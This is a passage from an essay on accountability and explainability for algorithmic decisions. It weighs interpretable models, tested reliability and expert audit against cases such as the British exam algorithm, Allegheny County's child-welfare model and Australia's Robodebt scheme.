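Rudin's list is a counterexample, since anyone could have named age and earlier offences as relevant, but the limits came from the data. People can also recognise a bad reason without a complete list of good ones. A radiologist can reject a diagnosis that depends on a hospital's printed label, even if she couldn't list every sign of pneumonia. The sensible part of his argument is the warning that a forum can't judge an explanation until someone has decided what would count as a good reason.

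Robbins thinks the explanation should go mainly to the operator. A doctor, for example, can tell whether the highlighted part of a brain scan supports a diagnosis, but the patient usually can't. Giving the explanation to the doctor is reasonable if the purpose is to help the doctor control the diagnosis, but less reasonable if the purpose is accountability, because the doctor works for the hospital that has to give the account.

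### Tested reliability

For some uses, Robbins would ask only whether a system works. He describes a program that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster on average. Requiring the program to give reasons would have kept it out of use.

The philosopher Alex John London made a broader case for this approach in a 2019 paper on opaque medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly how lithium steadies a patient's mood. They rely on these drugs because trials and long experience show that they work. Relying on a plausible explanation can be dangerous. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats can lead to sudden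 death. In a later randomised trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo.

In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave the view a philosophical basis called computational reliabilism. They hold that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm reliably produces correct results. She can learn whether it does from tests against known cases, its track record and expert knowledge, without following the calculation. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, which they can often reach more directly. Someone worried about discrimination, for example, can compare a model's results for different groups.

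Testing suits accountability quite well. A regulator can ask whether a lender tested its model, who did the testing and what they found, and can punish a lender that didn't test. Grote and Paulo rely on independent institutions for much the same reason.

However, a model that is reliable overall can be unreliable for some of the people it affects. Robbins mentions a program that classified moles better than dermatologists did but performed poorly on dark skin. Suppose the program is right about 95 per cent of 900 light-skinned patients and 70 per cent of 100 dark-skinned ones, while dermatologists are right about 88 per cent of both groups. The program gets 925 cases right and the dermatologists 880, but the program is wrong about 30 of the dark-skinned patients and the dermatologists about 12. Testing each group separately, as Krishnan would recommend, would reveal this, but only for groups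 that somebody thought to test.

Credit raises a more serious problem. If the program calls a mole malignant, a biopsy soon shows whether it was right, but a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could refuse a thousand reliable borrowers a year and its model would still look excellent, because its records cover only the loans it made. The lender could lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but this costs money and few lenders would do it voluntarily. The comparison with aspirin is therefore weakest for the decisions that most concern Esposito, such as loans and jobs.

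Durán and Jongsma themselves say that a reliable result doesn't determine what a doctor should do. A doctor with an accurate prognosis may still have to ask whether the patient wants the treatment.

### Experts who check on the public's behalf

Most people, including scientists, trust a great deal of science that they can't follow. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it, so they had to rely on each other. The rest of us rely on them partly because rival groups repeat important experiments and scientists lose their reputations if they cheat. Perhaps the same division of labour could work for algorithms, with experts understanding or testing a model and institutions showing the public that this has been done.

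The philosopher Seth Lazar connects explanation with legitimacy, meaning whether those who hold power are entitled to it. Pamuk lists Lazar's requirements as clear and accessible rules, no discrimination and proper authorisation. Lawyers and technical experts can check most of this without involving the public. Pamuk calls the approach forensic because it involves comparing a system with existing standards.

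She thinks the British exam algorithm shows what such a check can miss. Almost 40 per cent of pupils received lower grades than they had expected, and good pupils at large state schools suffered most. Yet the algorithm was legitimate by Lazar's requirements, because the government had authorised it, it followed fixed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. The public judged it by a political standard and saw it as one more advantage for private schools. The head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department both left their posts.

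Pamuk concludes that officials owe the public a "system-level justification" that explains why they set up a system, what they told it to optimise, and who gains and loses by it. In her example of a grading algorithm, people can debate whether preventing grade inflation was worth the harm to good pupils at weak schools without comprehending the model. That algorithm is simple, as she acknowledges, but officials could answer the same questions about a neural network if they had measured its effects.

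Experts are still necessary when a dispute is about the model itself. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court held that a murder defendant's experts could examine the source code of a program that had linked him to DNA evidence. The defendant didn't have to understand the code himself, because his experts would. JUST-AI's *Publication alert* draws the lesson from this case and *Loomis* that if nobody can prove an output is accurate, the companies that supply and use the system should say why they believed it was. This lesson would suit many opaque systems.

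But experts don't always agree. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to help staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The county has been unusually open, publishing its methods and inviting outside evaluations. As Pamuk recounts, the model's designers found that it had reduced racial bias, and an evaluation the county commissioned found no significant bias. Other researchers found that the predictions had racial disparities, and that these had less effect only because the staff distrusted the model. Parents in the county can't tell who is right, and Pamuk complains that officials never defended their choices in a forum those parents could reach.

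The comparison with science also has limits, because an auditor who exposes a lender's mistake may lose a client, while a physicist can build a reputation by correcting rivals. These experts need the same independence from the lender as the advisers who help people contest decisions, and the freedom to publish what they find.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme that averaged people's yearly incomes, is a difficult case for all of these views. Its formula was easy to understand because it only divided yearly income by 26. Even so, the scheme ran from 2015 to 2019, and a federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

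Before Robodebt, officials who saw a mismatch between tax records and welfare records would usually investigate it, such as by contacting the employer. The scheme shifted most of this work to the recipients. A person who got a letter had to prove what she had earned in each fortnight, sometimes several years earlier. If she didn't reply or couldn't find her payslips, the department averaged her income and sent her a bill.

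A woman might work in a café for six months and then correctly claim benefits. She might fully understand the averaging and be able to explain the error in a sentence. But the department asks for evidence, and she still owes the money because the café has closed and she has no payslips.

There were also forums that could review the department's decisions. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people couldn't easily find and use the ruling. In Bovens's terms, a forum had questioned and judged the department, but the department faced no consequences beyond the single case. The government gave in only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato took it to the Federal Court. A royal commission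 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023.

The transparency of the formula clearly wasn't enough, although Rudin never claimed that it would be. The view that a forum needs power as well as explanations explains the failure better, because the tribunal lacked power. A reliability test comparing a few hundred averaged debts with real payslips would have exposed the scheme quickly, but the government was mainly interested in how much money the scheme would save. Experts did raise a concern, since government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but nobody outside the government knew about their advice, and officials went ahead.

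Comprehension did help, because the formula was simple enough for journalists, campaigners and lawyers to tell the public what was wrong. If a neural network had produced the same debts, the scheme might have lasted longer. But the burden of proof seems to have mattered more. If the department had needed evidence of each fortnight's income before sending a bill, the woman from the café could have kept her money without understanding the formula.

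### Who takes the blame

In Australia the burden fell on the people the scheme affected, but it can also fall on operators. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

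One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed. The operators took this to mean that the valve was shut, and they made the accident worse. Many early accounts blamed them, though their interpretation was reasonable and the panel did not show whether the valve had actually closed.

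An explanation can put a loan officer in the same position. Suppose she approves 60 decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every eight minutes. Every file includes a chart of reasons, and she must confirm that she has read it. If a refusal turns out to be discriminatory, the bank can say that she had the reasons in front of her and signed. Yet in several of the experiments on advice from AI, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. The chart may therefore have helped cause her mistake while making it look more like her fault.

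Sometimes an operator does deserve blame. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, but prosecutors brought no charges against the company. Before blaming an operator, a forum should ask whether she had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm, and then who decided how much of each she would get.

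Applicants can be blamed for a decision even when the explanation they receive is true. Pamuk observes that counterfactuals rest on the idea that something about the individual caused the bad result. If the exam regulator had sent them to pupils, an excellent pupil at a weak state school might have learned that she needed a higher rank in her class. She would have worked harder, and nobody would have asked why her school's past results counted against her. Similarly, Robodebt's letters asked people to explain a discrepancy, so those who failed to do so seemed to have brought the debt on themselves.

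### Agreement and remaining conflicts

People who disagree about comprehension could still accept many of the same rules. An identifiable organisation should answer for each decision, and it should not be able to excuse itself by saying that the model is too complex. The judgment in the Vienna case already forbids that excuse in European data protection law. The organisation should keep the records and the version of the model needed to test its explanations, and an independent outsider should do the testing. Once an affected person has raised a reasonable doubt, the organisation should have to show that its decision was right. If a forum finds a fault that affects many people, the forum should be able to correct the decision for all of them, including those who never complained.

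None of these rules requires the affected person to understand the model. Some require other people to know a great deal about its behaviour, and the rule about proof gives the organisation a strong reason to find out.

The disagreement is sharpest when an opaque model is more accurate. Suppose a readable model finds 80 of every 100 tumours and a neural network finds 85. London would presumably choose the network, because five more patients would get treatment in time. Rudin would first ask whether the hospital had seriously tried to improve the readable model. If it had, her own rule might allow the network, since the readable model can't do the same task equally well. Bovens's definition doesn't settle which model to use, because the hospital can answer for either choice.

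It seems reasonable to decide such cases by asking whether people discover the mistakes. Biopsies and later scans reveal many of the network's errors, so a forum can judge it by its results. Wrongful refusals of loans and jobs mostly stay hidden. The case for a readable model is much stronger there, because people can find faults in its rules without knowing which refusals were wrong.

People also disagree about who should judge. Lazar's requirements suit courts and regulators, which can apply existing law with help from experts. Pamuk wants the public to judge, by standards that may change with the next election. Public judgement has obvious advantages for a school exam that affects every family in the country, but it is riskier for an unpopular minority. Welfare recipients in Australia, for example, needed a court to protect them from a policy that an elected government had introduced.

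Finally, a lender could have excellent auditors, a model that is fair on average and a regulator ready to fine it, and still send our applicant a one-line refusal. That would satisfy anyone who cares only about reliable models and strong regulators. She would have little ground for complaint under London's argument, but she would have grounds under Vredenburgh's, because she still couldn't plan for her next application or notice a mistake in her own file.
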